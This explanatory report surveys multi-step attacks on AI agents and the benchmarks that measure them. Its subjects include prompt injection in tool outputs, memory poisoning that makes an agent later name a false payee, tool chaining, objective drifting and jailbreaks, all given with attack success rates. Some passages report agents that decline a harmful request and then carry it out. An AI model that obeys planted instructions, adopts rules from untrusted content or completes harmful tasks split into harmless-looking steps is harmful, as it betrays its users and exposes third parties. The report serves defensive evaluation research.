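# Why there is no standard test for multi-step attacks on AI agents

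## What is a multi-step attack on an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on the results. A user might ask one to reconcile a month of expenses or fix a bug in a program, and the agent will open files, run commands and send messages until the job is done. A multi-step attack, or long-horizon attack, makes the agent serve the attacker's purpose over several of these steps, or over several separate tasks, rather than through one malicious input. The attacker may scatter instructions across several web pages, or get a false rule into the agent's stored notes and wait for the agent to act on it.

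Most tests of an agent's resistance to attack are simpler than a multi-step attack. A single-input benchmark presents one fixed malicious input and scores the immediate response. Many other agent security problems have no standard test, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Single-input tests miss longer attacks because of how agents work.

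### The agent loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent through its harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and runs it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message.

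An agent could make hundreds of tool calls between a user's message and the reply, Bolin notes. The text that each call returns goes into the prompt alongside the user's own words, though the user may never look at it. If the user then writes again, the harness sends the earlier messages and tool calls along with the new message, so a sentence that the agent read in a file at the start can still be in the prompt many steps later. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one query. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and anything the shorter version leaves out is no longer in the prompt.

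A session is one task or conversation with its own working context, which the harness clears at the end. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information that the agent stores in one session and can retrieve in later ones. Some products keep this memory in a database for each user, and others keep it in plain files. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) gives two reasons for persistent memory: the agent learns a user's preferences, and it builds up working knowledge of a field that makes it better at the job. Microsoft also points out that agents usually write to memory asynchronously from the conversation, which complicates any safeguard that relies on a person approving the agent's actions.

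### Where an attacker can enter

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark for long-horizon attacks, write the whole interaction as a sequence of four-part steps:

⟨p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁⟩ … ⟨pᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ, rᵢ⟩ … ⟨pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ⟩

Here p is the user's instruction, a is the agent's action (such as a tool call), o is the resulting observation from the environment, and r is the agent's response to the user. The notation also covers the common case where the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone.

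The attacker wants the agent to carry out a malicious task, T*. If the attacker is the user, they replace some of the instructions p with adversarial ones, p*. If the attacker is an outsider, they leave the user's instructions alone and replace some of the observations o with doctored ones, o*, by planting text in an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository. Either attack succeeds if the agent's actions together accomplish T*, even if T* isn't stated in any one instruction or recognizable in any one action.

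An agent may follow instructions it finds on a web page. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), attributes this weakness to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. It compares the weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database treats text a visitor typed into a form as a command and runs it. In an agent, the harness pastes the page into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to determine which to obey.

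NIST's terms for these attacks follow the same division. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. Direct prompt injection is the subset of these attacks in which the user adds instructions meant to override more trusted ones, such as those of the application's designer. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the victim is often the user. NIST calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions.

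A threat model states who the attacker is, what they can see and change, and what they want. Replacing p requires what NIST calls query access, the ability to send the system messages. Replacing o requires resource control, the ability to alter material that the system will read. The attacker may want to disrupt the service, corrupt its output, extract private information or get around restrictions on its use. The attacker's knowledge also matters, but the terms for it are not used consistently. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced). Jiang and colleagues require much less knowledge, applying the term to an attacker who can read the agent's internal reasoning.

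Within this scheme, Jiang and colleagues distinguish five families of attack. The first two are carried out by a malicious user. In intent hijacking, the user persuades the agent over several turns to do a task it would refuse if asked outright. In tool chaining, the user splits the task into tool calls that each look harmless. The other three work through the agent's environment. In task injection, planted text connects the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps. For example, an agent adding a calendar event finds a reason to search the inbox, and there finds a reason to send an email. In objective drifting, the environment gradually shifts the agent's goal. A shopping agent told to favour low prices might keep encountering product descriptions that nudge it towards a brand, none of them alarming when read alone. In memory poisoning, the attacker gets malicious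 content into the agent's persistent memory so that it affects later behaviour.

Jiang and colleagues also include adaptation in their account of a long-horizon attack. Their attacker watches what the agent does and rewrites the next input accordingly. An adaptive attacker is more dangerous, but an attack can unfold over time without one, because a single fixed text is enough if the agent stores it.

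### Attacks that outlast their source

If an agent has memory, an attacker can plant malicious content in it days before the harm occurs, instead of having to, as Microsoft puts it, "win" in a single prompt. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that attackers can write to memory by direct or indirect prompt injection, because ordinary conversation controls what the system remembers.

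OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, describes in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) a flaw that Cisco researchers found in a released product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. If a developer copied a software project, let the agent help, and approved the installation of the packages the project needed, malicious content in the project could reach the agent's persistent memory and global settings. It could then keep shaping the agent's behaviour in other projects, even after a reboot. Anthropic closed that path by no longer placing user memories in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gives the most weight.

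Some marketers try this. Microsoft security researchers found more than 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, behind web buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The prompts try to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. These figures count attempts and don't measure how often an assistant complied.

### A worked example: the expense report

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that cross from one session to another, includes an example involving an expense report. The company's records show that the reimbursement should go to Northstar Travel. During one session, the agent reads an imported note containing an instruction to name a different firm, Harbor Clearing, in future expense summaries, and saves this as a default rule. Someone then removes the note. In a later session, the user asks for a routine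 summary of the report, and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient.

In the notation above, the attacker replaced one observation in the first session and changed nothing in the second. The second session's instruction is genuine, and the note is gone from its environment. The attack reaches the second session through the agent's memory, which has no separate symbol in the four-part step. Wang and colleagues use a different notation that includes it. In session s, the agent receives a task xₛ, works in an environment Eₛ, and has access to a memory Mₛ that carries over when the session ends.

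They also distinguish between authority, retention and adoption. The writer of the note may have been entitled to supply information about expenses, but had no authority to set rules for the agent. The agent retained the rule anyway, and then adopted it in a later decision. An agent can store a bad rule without following it, so the attack needs both retention and adoption, and a defence could stop it at either point.

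Testers usually look for such attacks with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different agents can face the same test. Agent security benchmarks commonly report attack success rate (ASR) and utility. ASR is the share of attack attempts that succeed, though each study defines success for itself. Utility is how well the agent completes its legitimate tasks. Testers need both figures because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect ASR of zero but complete no legitimate tasks.

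A test that covered only the first session, and scored only the agent's immediate response, would count the attack as a failure, because the agent had read some files, saved a convention and reported back, but no summary had gone wrong yet. Testing only the second session would also miss the attack, because that session contains no malicious input. Checking whether the agent completed the task would not reveal the problem either, since the summary the user asked for is there, with every field filled in. A monitor looking for erratic behaviour, such as loops or contradictions, would find none. Wang and colleagues therefore score these outcomes separately. Averaged over the set-ups they tried, the agent adopted the attacker's choice, completed the task and did nothing visibly odd in more than half of the indirect-injection episodes in which it had stored the rule.

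This example gives the attacker an advantage that is easy to miss. In the benchmark's version of the first session, the user asks the agent to adopt the workflow conventions in the imported material, and so unknowingly authorises the false rule. An agent given a narrower request might store nothing. The firms and records are also invented, and no money moves. The test checks for a wrong name in a summary as a proxy for harm, but an attentive accountant might still notice the error.

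Spreading an attack over two sessions also complicates the ASR. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, and the agent stores the rule in 50 of them and later follows it in 40 of those 50. The ASR is 40 per cent if the study divides by all attempts and 80 per cent if it divides by those in which the agent stored the rule. Wang and colleagues' main figures use the second denominator. Jiang and colleagues measure the fraction of cases in which the agent fully achieves the malicious objective.

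### Attacks on the agent and harm that starts with it

An agent could also name the wrong recipient without any attacker involved, because it misread a record or pursued its goal in a way that nobody wanted. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes adversarial attacks (including indirect prompt injection and training data poisoning), models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat. Its examples of the last are misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a system meets the literal terms of its goal but defeats its purpose. Elsewhere, NIST describes this last category as harm "even in the absence of adversarial inputs".

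Long-horizon attacks are a type of adversarial attack. An agent may behave the same way when it fails for other reasons, and some of the same safeguards will help, since a limit on what an agent can send or delete works whatever caused the mistake. But a test of attacks has to vary what the attacker does, and it needs a comparison run without the attacker to show that the agent would otherwise have got the answer right.

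Attacking an agent is different from using one as a weapon, and both NIST's request and the Frontier Model Forum's brief exclude criminals' use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. Some cases are both, however. When Jiang and colleagues treat the user as the adversary, the user manipulates an agent into doing harm it would otherwise refuse to do, which both attacks the agent's safeguards and misuses the agent. Indirect prompt injection and memory poisoning are more clearly attacks on the agent, because the user has asked for something legitimate and somebody else has interfered with the result.

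## What do the established agent security benchmarks measure?

Most research on agent security still builds on a few benchmarks from 2024. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) test agents that come across malicious instructions in a tool's output. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2024) adds attacks on other parts of an agent, including its memory. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) tests agents whose own user asks for something harmful. All four use simulated tools, so the agents don't move real money or send real email. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) found only four purpose-built agent security benchmarks that more than one study used, including InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

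| Benchmark | Attacker | Size | Tools | How testers judge the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | An outsider who plants text in one tool's output | 1,054 cases | Simulated, with the first output written in advance | Did the agent call the attacker's tool next? |
| AgentDojo | An outsider who plants text in emails, files or web pages | 629 cases in the first version | Simulated applications that record every change | Does the final state meet the attacker's goal? |
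| ASB | Someone who can alter prompts, tool outputs or memory, and add a tool | 400 attack tasks | Simulated, with fixed replies | Did the agent call the attacker's tool? |
| AgentHarm | The user | 440 tasks | Simulated, with scripted replies | How much of the harmful task did the agent complete? |

### Malicious instructions in a tool's output

Each InjecAgent case tests how a model responds to a tool output that contains a malicious instruction. For example, a user might ask for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and starts by giving the model that tool's output. The attack succeeds if the model then calls the tool the attacker wants, for example to transfer money or unlock a door. Stealing data takes two steps, because the agent must fetch the private information and then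 send it to the attacker. For these cases, GPT-4 makes up the data that the first step would have returned.

Zhan and colleagues combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to produce the 1,054 cases. GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, followed the attacker's instructions in 24 per cent of cases. That rose to 47 per cent when the attacker added a stock sentence meant to override the model's earlier instructions. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for calling tools followed the attacker's instructions only about 7 per cent of the time, with or without the sentence. Claude 2's rate fell from 11.4 to 3.4 per cent when the sentence was added, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognize. These rates exclude responses that made no sense, since failing to produce a valid tool call doesn't show that a model can resist an attack.

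In InjecAgent, an attack's success was more closely tied to the user's request than to the attacker's instruction. Attacks worked better when the instruction was planted in a field that allows almost any text, such as the body of a social media post, than in a narrow one, such as the name of a calendar event, probably because an instruction looks less out of place in free text. But InjecAgent fills the field with only the attacker's instruction, whereas a real attacker could hide it in an otherwise ordinary review.

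AgentDojo requires the agent to complete the whole task. Its four environments imitate an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state, a stored record of data such as emails, bookings and transactions, which the agent's tools can read and change. The agent receives the user's request, works out which tools to call, and encounters the planted text while carrying out the task. Some user tasks need as many as 18 tool calls.

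Each attacker goal goes with every user task in the same environment, which gives the number of cases:

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629

The brackets give the number of user tasks and then the number of attacker goals for the office suite, Slack, travel and banking, in that order. Two short programs then check the result, one for whether the agent did what the user wanted and the other for whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because planted text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Shahriar and colleagues report that a later project, RedTeamCUA, found this weakness in OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer.

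Against GPT-4o, the best single attack in AgentDojo reached the attacker's goal in 47.7 per cent of cases. The rate was 92 per cent in the Slack environment, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads. It was zero for one travel task, in which the attacker wanted the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two. A check that covers only the whole goal counts this as a failed attack, even if the agent leaked the user's details.

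AgentDojo goes further than a strictly single-input benchmark because testers score how the whole task ends, not just the agent's next action. The attack is still simple, because the attacker writes the planted text before the agent starts and can't revise it as the agent works.

### Attacks on prompts and stored plans

Zhang and colleagues designed Agent Security Bench (ASB) to cover more of the places where an attacker can get in. It has ten agents, each with a job such as system administrator or financial analyst, and five ordinary tasks for each. The attacker adds a tool to the agent's toolkit and tries to get the agent to call it. The attack can come through the user's request, a tool's output, the agent's memory or the system prompt. The system prompt is a possible route because some companies buy their prompts from outside specialists, and a dishonest specialist could include worked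 examples that teach the agent to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears.

There are 16 attacks and 11 defences in ASB. (Shahriar and colleagues credit it with 27 attack classes, but that figure adds the two together.) Averaged over 13 models, the success rates were:

- 72.7 per cent for malicious text in the user's request
- 27.6 per cent for malicious text in a tool's output
- 42.1 per cent for the hidden trigger in the system prompt
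- 7.9 per cent for memory poisoning
- 84.3 per cent for an attack that combined the user's request, tool outputs and memory

The tools in ASB are the least realistic of the four sets. They take no parameters, so an agent can't send money to the wrong account or delete the wrong file. It can only call a tool or not call it, and the tool returns a fixed sentence reporting success. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because real services change and break down, which would make results hard to reproduce. As a result, an ASB score measures little beyond whether an attacker can influence the agent's choice of tool.

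The memory result in ASB covers only one type of memory, a store of past plans, and one type of goal, getting the agent to call a malicious tool. After finishing a task, an ASB agent saves its plan in a database, and before starting a new one it looks up plans for similar tasks to use as examples. The attacker gets a plan that includes the malicious tool into the database and waits for a later user to ask for something similar. The attack rarely worked, though its success rate varied from under 2 per cent for one model to nearly 26 per cent for another. A low rate doesn't mean that an agent would resist an attack like the one in the expense report example. The false reimbursement rule in that example is a standing instruction, not a sample plan, and the agent that followed it called no suspicious tool.

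### Harmful requests from the user

AgentHarm tests whether an agent refuses when the user asks it to do something plainly malicious. Nobody has tampered with the agent's surroundings. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote 110 tasks in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task comes in four versions, with more or less detail and with or without a hint about which tool to use first. A task requires two to eight tools, and the agent usually has to use information from one call in the next.

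AgentHarm grades each attempt against a manually written checklist, because a refusal rate alone wouldn't identify an agent that agrees to help but fails at the task. The checklist covers details such as whether the agent called the right functions in the right order and sent the message to the right address. An agent gets partial credit for completing part of the task, and a language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email is on topic. The harm score is an average of these grades, so it isn't an attack success rate in the sense that InjecAgent or AgentDojo uses.

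Mistral Large 2 had a harm score of 82.2 per cent without a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5 per cent and refused most requests. When Andriushchenko and colleagues used a jailbreak template that worked on chatbots, with only slight changes, Sonnet's score rose to 68.7 per cent.

AgentHarm's tasks take many steps, but the user tries to get past the agent's safeguards with a single message. Andriushchenko and colleagues list the absence of follow-up messages as a limitation. It is a large one for this report because it means AgentHarm doesn't test intent hijacking. An agent could do well on the benchmark and still comply with a harmful request on the fourth or fifth message.

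### Security and utility together

The 2024 benchmarks gave researchers shared environments, so they could test new defences on the same cases as old ones. US government testers later built on AgentDojo for their own evaluations. Three of the four benchmarks also prominently reported how well agents performed ordinary tasks, and ASB's results show why this was needed. Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest average attack success rate in ASB, at 19 per cent, but it completed none of its ordinary tasks.

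Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two measures:

net resilient performance = performance under no attack × (1 − ASR)

Mixtral scores zero by this formula. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first, with 43.56 per cent, because it completed every ordinary task, even though attacks on it succeeded 56 per cent of the time. Great competence can therefore make up for poor security in the score, a trade-off that a bank choosing an agent to handle payments might not accept.

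AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) separately reports how many user tasks an agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. These measures show how a defence affects the agent's ordinary work as well as its security. A program that scanned tool outputs for injected instructions stopped many attacks, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Other defences increased the number of tasks completed without an attack, presumably because they drew the model's attention back to the user's request.

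Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a harmless version of each harmful task to check whether a jailbreak makes an agent less capable. The harmless version of a task about obtaining a forged passport, for example, asks the agent to report a lost one to a consulate. When the jailbroken Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9 per cent on the harmful tasks and 82 per cent on the harmless ones, so the jailbreak had removed the refusals without making the agent less capable.

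### Scores for newer models

All the figures above come from models that their developers have since replaced, so they are not a reliable guide to how newer models would perform. In AgentDojo, the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they attempted them, just as they failed at the user's. In ASB, attack success also rose with capability, but it fell among the strongest models, which refused more often. A newer model could therefore be easier to attack than its predecessors because it follows instructions better, or harder to attack because its developer has trained it to ignore an attacker's instructions.

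Researchers still run AgentDojo on current models, and it has grown to more than 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo environments and found that behaviour varied substantially from model to model. A result for one recent model is therefore a poor guide to the others.

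The length of the context can also change how often an agent refuses a task. Shahriar and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Hadeliya and colleagues, who padded AgentHarm tasks with extra text. With 200,000 tokens of context (a token is a word or part of one), Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from roughly 80 to 10 per cent, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5 to 40 per cent. The original AgentHarm tasks are short, so a refusal rate measured on them may not hold for an agent that has been working for hours.

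### Attacks that these benchmarks cannot detect

An AgentDojo case ends when the agent has handled one request, and the next case begins with a fresh context. Nothing the agent read in one case can influence another, so AgentDojo can't detect whether an agent is vulnerable to memory poisoning.

The reset also makes some defences look more effective than they are. The most effective one that Debenedetti and colleagues tried was a tool filter, in which the agent picks the tools that the user's task requires before reading anything untrusted and gives up the rest. An agent that only has to summarise some emails, for example, gives up the ability to send any, so planted text can't make it send one. The filter cut the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent in tests where the agent got only one task before being reset. It does not help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, which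 was true of 17 per cent of the cases. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it could also fail if a user gave the agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, because the planted text could tell the agent to wait for a task that requires the tools the attack needs.

InjecAgent is narrower. Each test is a single exchange between user and agent, and no attacker instruction needs more than two steps. Zhan and colleagues describe both restrictions as simplifications for a first benchmark.

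Simulated tools leave another gap. Shahriar and colleagues cite RAS-Eval, a later benchmark that runs real tools, where testers found 32 kinds of failure in real execution and 16 in simulation. But testing with real tools can be dangerous. RedTeamCUA objects that OS-Harm gives agents unrestricted browser access during attacks, so a successful attack could do actual damage. Simulation is a sensible way to test attacks such as stealing money from a bank, even if testers learn less about real banks from it.

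Most benchmarks in the wider literature test attacks that arrive through tool responses or the user's query. Shahriar and colleagues collected 274 papers on agent security. Of these, 86 deal with threats to agents, and 25 of those 86 are benchmark papers. They sorted the benchmark papers by entry point, the channel through which an attack reaches the agent. Fourteen cover tool responses, nine cover the user's query, and only one covers persistent memory. None covers messages between agents or an agent's reflections, which are reviews of its own work that feed back into its reasoning.

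Convenience is probably part of the explanation. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that so much attack research starts with malicious queries partly because a tester can type one without building any tools, memory or second agent. But the two zeros mean different things. Five papers in the collection attack agents through the messages they exchange, and one of them reports having no benchmark to compare its results with. The collection contains no attacks through reflections, and nobody has shown whether that channel is safe.

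The count for memory is out of date because Shahriar and colleagues only searched for papers published up to May 2026, and newer memory benchmarks now exist. Before these appeared, researchers studying memory poisoning generally had to build their own tests, since the established benchmarks erased evidence of the poisoning between tasks.

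## Why does resistance to one malicious input not guarantee resistance over many steps?

An agent that ignores the text planted in an AgentDojo email has resisted a single attempt in a fairly short context. In a longer attack, the attacker can split a harmful task into steps that look harmless, learn from a refusal, or shift the agent's goal a little at a time. The agent's context also fills up as it works, and the harness may already have made the model less likely to refuse.

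### The AgentLAB results

Most of the direct evidence comes from AgentLAB, which Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026 and presented later that year at ICML, a machine learning conference. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and covers nine categories of risk. The environments come from AgentDojo and three other projects, including WebShop, a simulated online shop.

Language models play the attacker. In the default set-up, GPT-5.1 plans the attack, a version of Qwen-3 without its safety training writes the messages, and another copy of GPT-5.1 judges whether the attack is working. If the agent doesn't comply, the attacker rewrites the message. A turn is one round of this exchange. Each family of attack has a limit of between 5 and 20 turns, such as 7 for intent hijacking and 20 for tool chaining.

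GPT-5.1 therefore serves as the planner, the judge and, in some runs, the target. A lenient judge could inflate the success rates, though Jiang and colleagues chose cases whose outcomes a program can check.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The first column of figures is for a single fixed injection, included for comparison, and the other five are for the long-horizon families.

| Model | Single fixed injection | Task injection | Objective drifting | Memory poisoning | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining |
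|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 48.0 | 78.1 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 67.4 | 34.6 | 53.3 | 90.4 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 74.0 | 94.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08 | 21.5 | 73.7 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 46.2 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 73.3 |

Jiang and colleagues also give each model an overall rate. For five of the models, this is the mean of the five long-horizon columns, ranging from 28.9 per cent for Claude to 81.5 per cent for Qwen-3. For GPT-5.1, they report 69.9 per cent, but the mean is 60.2 per cent. The reported figure is probably a mistake, because it matches the mean without task injection, the attack that GPT-5.1 resisted best. The project's website repeats the figure. The newest of these models are about a year old.

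### Harmless-looking steps

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on every model. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. (This team overlaps with AgentLAB's and is separate from the Wang and colleagues who built MemHarmBench.) A user asks an agent to find a strategy document, then look up a contact, then email the document to that contact. Each step is routine office work, but together they send a confidential document to an executive at a potential competitor.

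A check that looks at one action at a time has little basis for stopping any of these. The harm is only apparent if, when the email is about to go out, the system still has a record of what the document contained and who the recipient is. A single-input test doesn't require such a record, because it gives the model the whole malicious request at once.

Even short chains can work. When Wang and colleagues grouped their attacks on a GPT-5.1 agent by length, chains of one or two turns worked 89.7 per cent of the time, and chains of five or more always worked. The longer chains had different goals from the shorter ones, so length alone may not explain the difference.

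Claude resisted every injection, fixed or adaptive, but tool chaining worked on it in 73.3 per cent of cases, so resistance to one attack can reveal little about resistance to another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Claude's safeguards recognize direct persuasion but not a malicious task split into small steps. The two attacks also differ in who the attacker is. An injection comes from an outsider, and an agent can defend itself by ignoring anything its user didn't ask for. In tool chaining the attacker is the user, so that defence doesn't work.

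Some successful chains are also hard to count as security failures, because people send confidential documents to outside partners, and an agent usually can't tell whether its user has permission to share them.

### Feedback and gradual drift

A refusal ends a single-input test, but in a conversation it gives the attacker information to use in the next attempt. An attacker trying intent hijacking might pose as an auditor, spend a few turns on plausible audit work, and reword any request the agent refuses. Successful intent hijacking attempts against Qwen-3 took 4.6 turns on average, compared with 8.5 for tool chaining, in which the attacker has to obtain each tool call separately.

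Sometimes an agent abandons its refusal on its own. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) observed web agents that apologised, declined a harmful request, and then carried it out. They call this inconsistent rejection, and they attribute it to the way an agent revises its approach after each new observation, which may eventually lead it to try something it had ruled out. A test that scored only the first reply would record these cases as refusals.

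Objective drifting works more slowly. In one AgentLAB case, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt and told the agent to keep the cost down. In an unaltered shop, the agent bought one for $13.71. When the attacker added praise for premium products to the search results and product pages, it bought one for $49.99. Neither purchase looks malicious, and both were within the user's $70 budget. To detect the attack, Jiang and colleagues had to compare the agent's spending with what it spent in the unaltered shop.

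However, the drifting results don't separate gradual influence from ordinary prompt injection. Some of the planted text was subtle, but some was an explicit command to disregard the instruction to save money. An agent that overspent might have absorbed a bias over several pages or obeyed one sentence on the last page.

### One fixed injection and a longer one

AgentLAB compares one-shot and long-horizon versions of the same attack for only one family, task injection. The one-shot version is AgentDojo's "important message" attack, a fixed text that tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2.08 per cent of cases, while the long-horizon version succeeded in 21.5 per cent. A tester who ran only the one-shot version would have thought GPT-5.1 almost immune to task injection.

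The rate rose from 62.5 to 79.9 per cent for GPT-4o and only from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude's stayed at zero. The published rates are all consistent with a set of 144 cases. If there were 144 cases, Gemini's increase amounts to three extra successes.

For this one family, the fixed injection ranked the models in almost the same order as the long-horizon version, with only Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o swapping places, but it gave the wrong level of risk. For memory poisoning, the ranking was wrong too, as Llama-3.1 was the hardest model to attack and Gemini 3 Flash the easiest.

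The rise for GPT-5.1 has more than one possible cause, because the long-horizon attacker could do several things the one-shot attacker could not. It could plant text in several places, lead the agent through intermediate steps, read the agent's tool calls and reasoning, and rewrite the planted text after a failure. To measure how much the extra steps contribute, a tester would need a third attacker who plants a single text but has the same view of the agent and can rewrite the text just as often.

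More rounds also mean more chances. Jiang and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of rewriting. If these were independent tries that each worked 2.08 per cent of the time, at least one would succeed in

1 − (1 − 0.0208)⁵ ≈ 10 per cent

of cases, or nearly half the rate they measured for GPT-5.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 99 per cent, far above the actual 79.9. The tries are clearly not independent, probably because some cases are much harder than others, so the calculation can't settle how much of the rise is due to persistence.

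Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the number of turns and the amount of rewriting by varying them one at a time, using intent hijacking and task injection against GPT-4o and Qwen-3. Success rates climbed steeply as they raised the limit on turns. For task injection, the rate against GPT-4o rose from zero with no turns to about 80 per cent with five, and the rate against Qwen-3 levelled off near 90 per cent after three. Allowing more rewriting raised success rates more gradually. They conclude that the number of turns matters more than the amount of rewriting.

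That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment gives it limited support. Part of the increase comes from comparing attacks with zero turns, where there is no attack. Raising the turn limit can hardly lower the success rate, since any attack that succeeds within three turns also succeeds within five. The attacker in AgentLAB also adapts at every turn, so adding turns also adds adaptation.

Wang and colleagues ran the same two attacks on other models. The long-horizon injection succeeded more often than the fixed message against GPT-4o-mini (98.2 per cent to 69.6) and Llama-3.3 (92.9 to 71.4), but slightly less often against a larger Qwen-3 model (92.9 to 94.6). If a model already follows almost any instruction in its input, an attacker gains nothing by spreading the attack over many steps. The longer attack matters most for a model like GPT-5.1, whose developer has largely defended it against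 the simple one.

### How the harness affects refusals

The harness can weaken a model's refusals even if the attacker does nothing clever. Chiang and colleagues started with GPT-4o as a plain chatbot and added the parts of a web agent, using an open-source harness called OpenHands. At each stage they made the same 10 harmful requests, three times each, and counted clear refusals, in which the model declined and stopped:

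- GPT-4o alone: 100 per cent
- with the user's goal copied into the system prompt: 93.3 per cent
- with actions chosen one step at a time as well: 73.3 per cent
- with a running record of past actions and web pages as well: 53.3 per cent

The full agent completed the harmful task in a third of the runs. The last two additions also allow an agent to work over many steps. When the model had to plan all its actions in advance instead of choosing them one by one, refusals fell by 10 percentage points instead of 20. Writing out the whole plan may make the model more likely to detect its purpose.

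The parts also interact. Choosing actions step by step affected refusals only when the user's goal was in the system prompt. Chiang and colleagues suspect that safety training rarely includes harmful goals there, so the model is less prepared to refuse them. The harness also rewords the user's request before the model sees it, which apparently made some harmful requests sound milder. Switching this off raised clear refusals from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent.

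Each percentage comes from only 30 responses by one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and repeating a request three times provides less evidence than testing three different requests. The drop from 100 to 53.3 per cent represents 14 responses, so it is harder to attribute to chance than the drop from 100 to 93.3 per cent, which represents two.

Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*. They wrote 100 harmful tasks for browser agents, called BrowserART, and paired each with a similar request for a chatbot. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12 per cent of the harmful behaviours in chat and 74 per cent as a browser agent. When people reworded the requests to get around refusals, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100, and an agent running o1-preview, a model that reasons before it answers, attempted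 63.

Kumar and colleagues kept the meaning of the chat requests in the browser versions but added details, such as an email address, so that the agent could finish without asking questions. They scored whether the agent tried to do harm, even if it failed, because they were testing its safeguards rather than its skill.

An agent may attempt many more harmful tasks than it completes. When Chiang and colleagues moved their agent from imitation websites to real ones, clear refusals fell from 53.3 to 10 per cent, but completed harm also fell, from 33.3 to 3.3 per cent, because the real sites were too complicated for the agent to use well. A more capable agent might manage them, so the low rate of completed harm is not very reassuring.

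Shahriar and colleagues found that about two in five of the attacks they surveyed either carry over unchanged from plain language models or become more effective against agents. They conclude that a model's safety training does not fully transfer when it gets tools, memory and autonomy. They also note that agents built for security testing often perform tasks that the underlying model refuses when asked directly. This is a reason to test the complete agent, since a refusal rate measured on the model alone could greatly overstate the agent's safety, even without a long-horizon attack.

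### Long contexts

An agent that has worked for hours has a lot of text in its context, which can also change what it refuses. In the AgentHarm experiment described earlier, from *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used the simplest version of each task, which every model could solve without padding. They added up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or descriptions of other tasks. This padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often and Grok 4 Fast less often.

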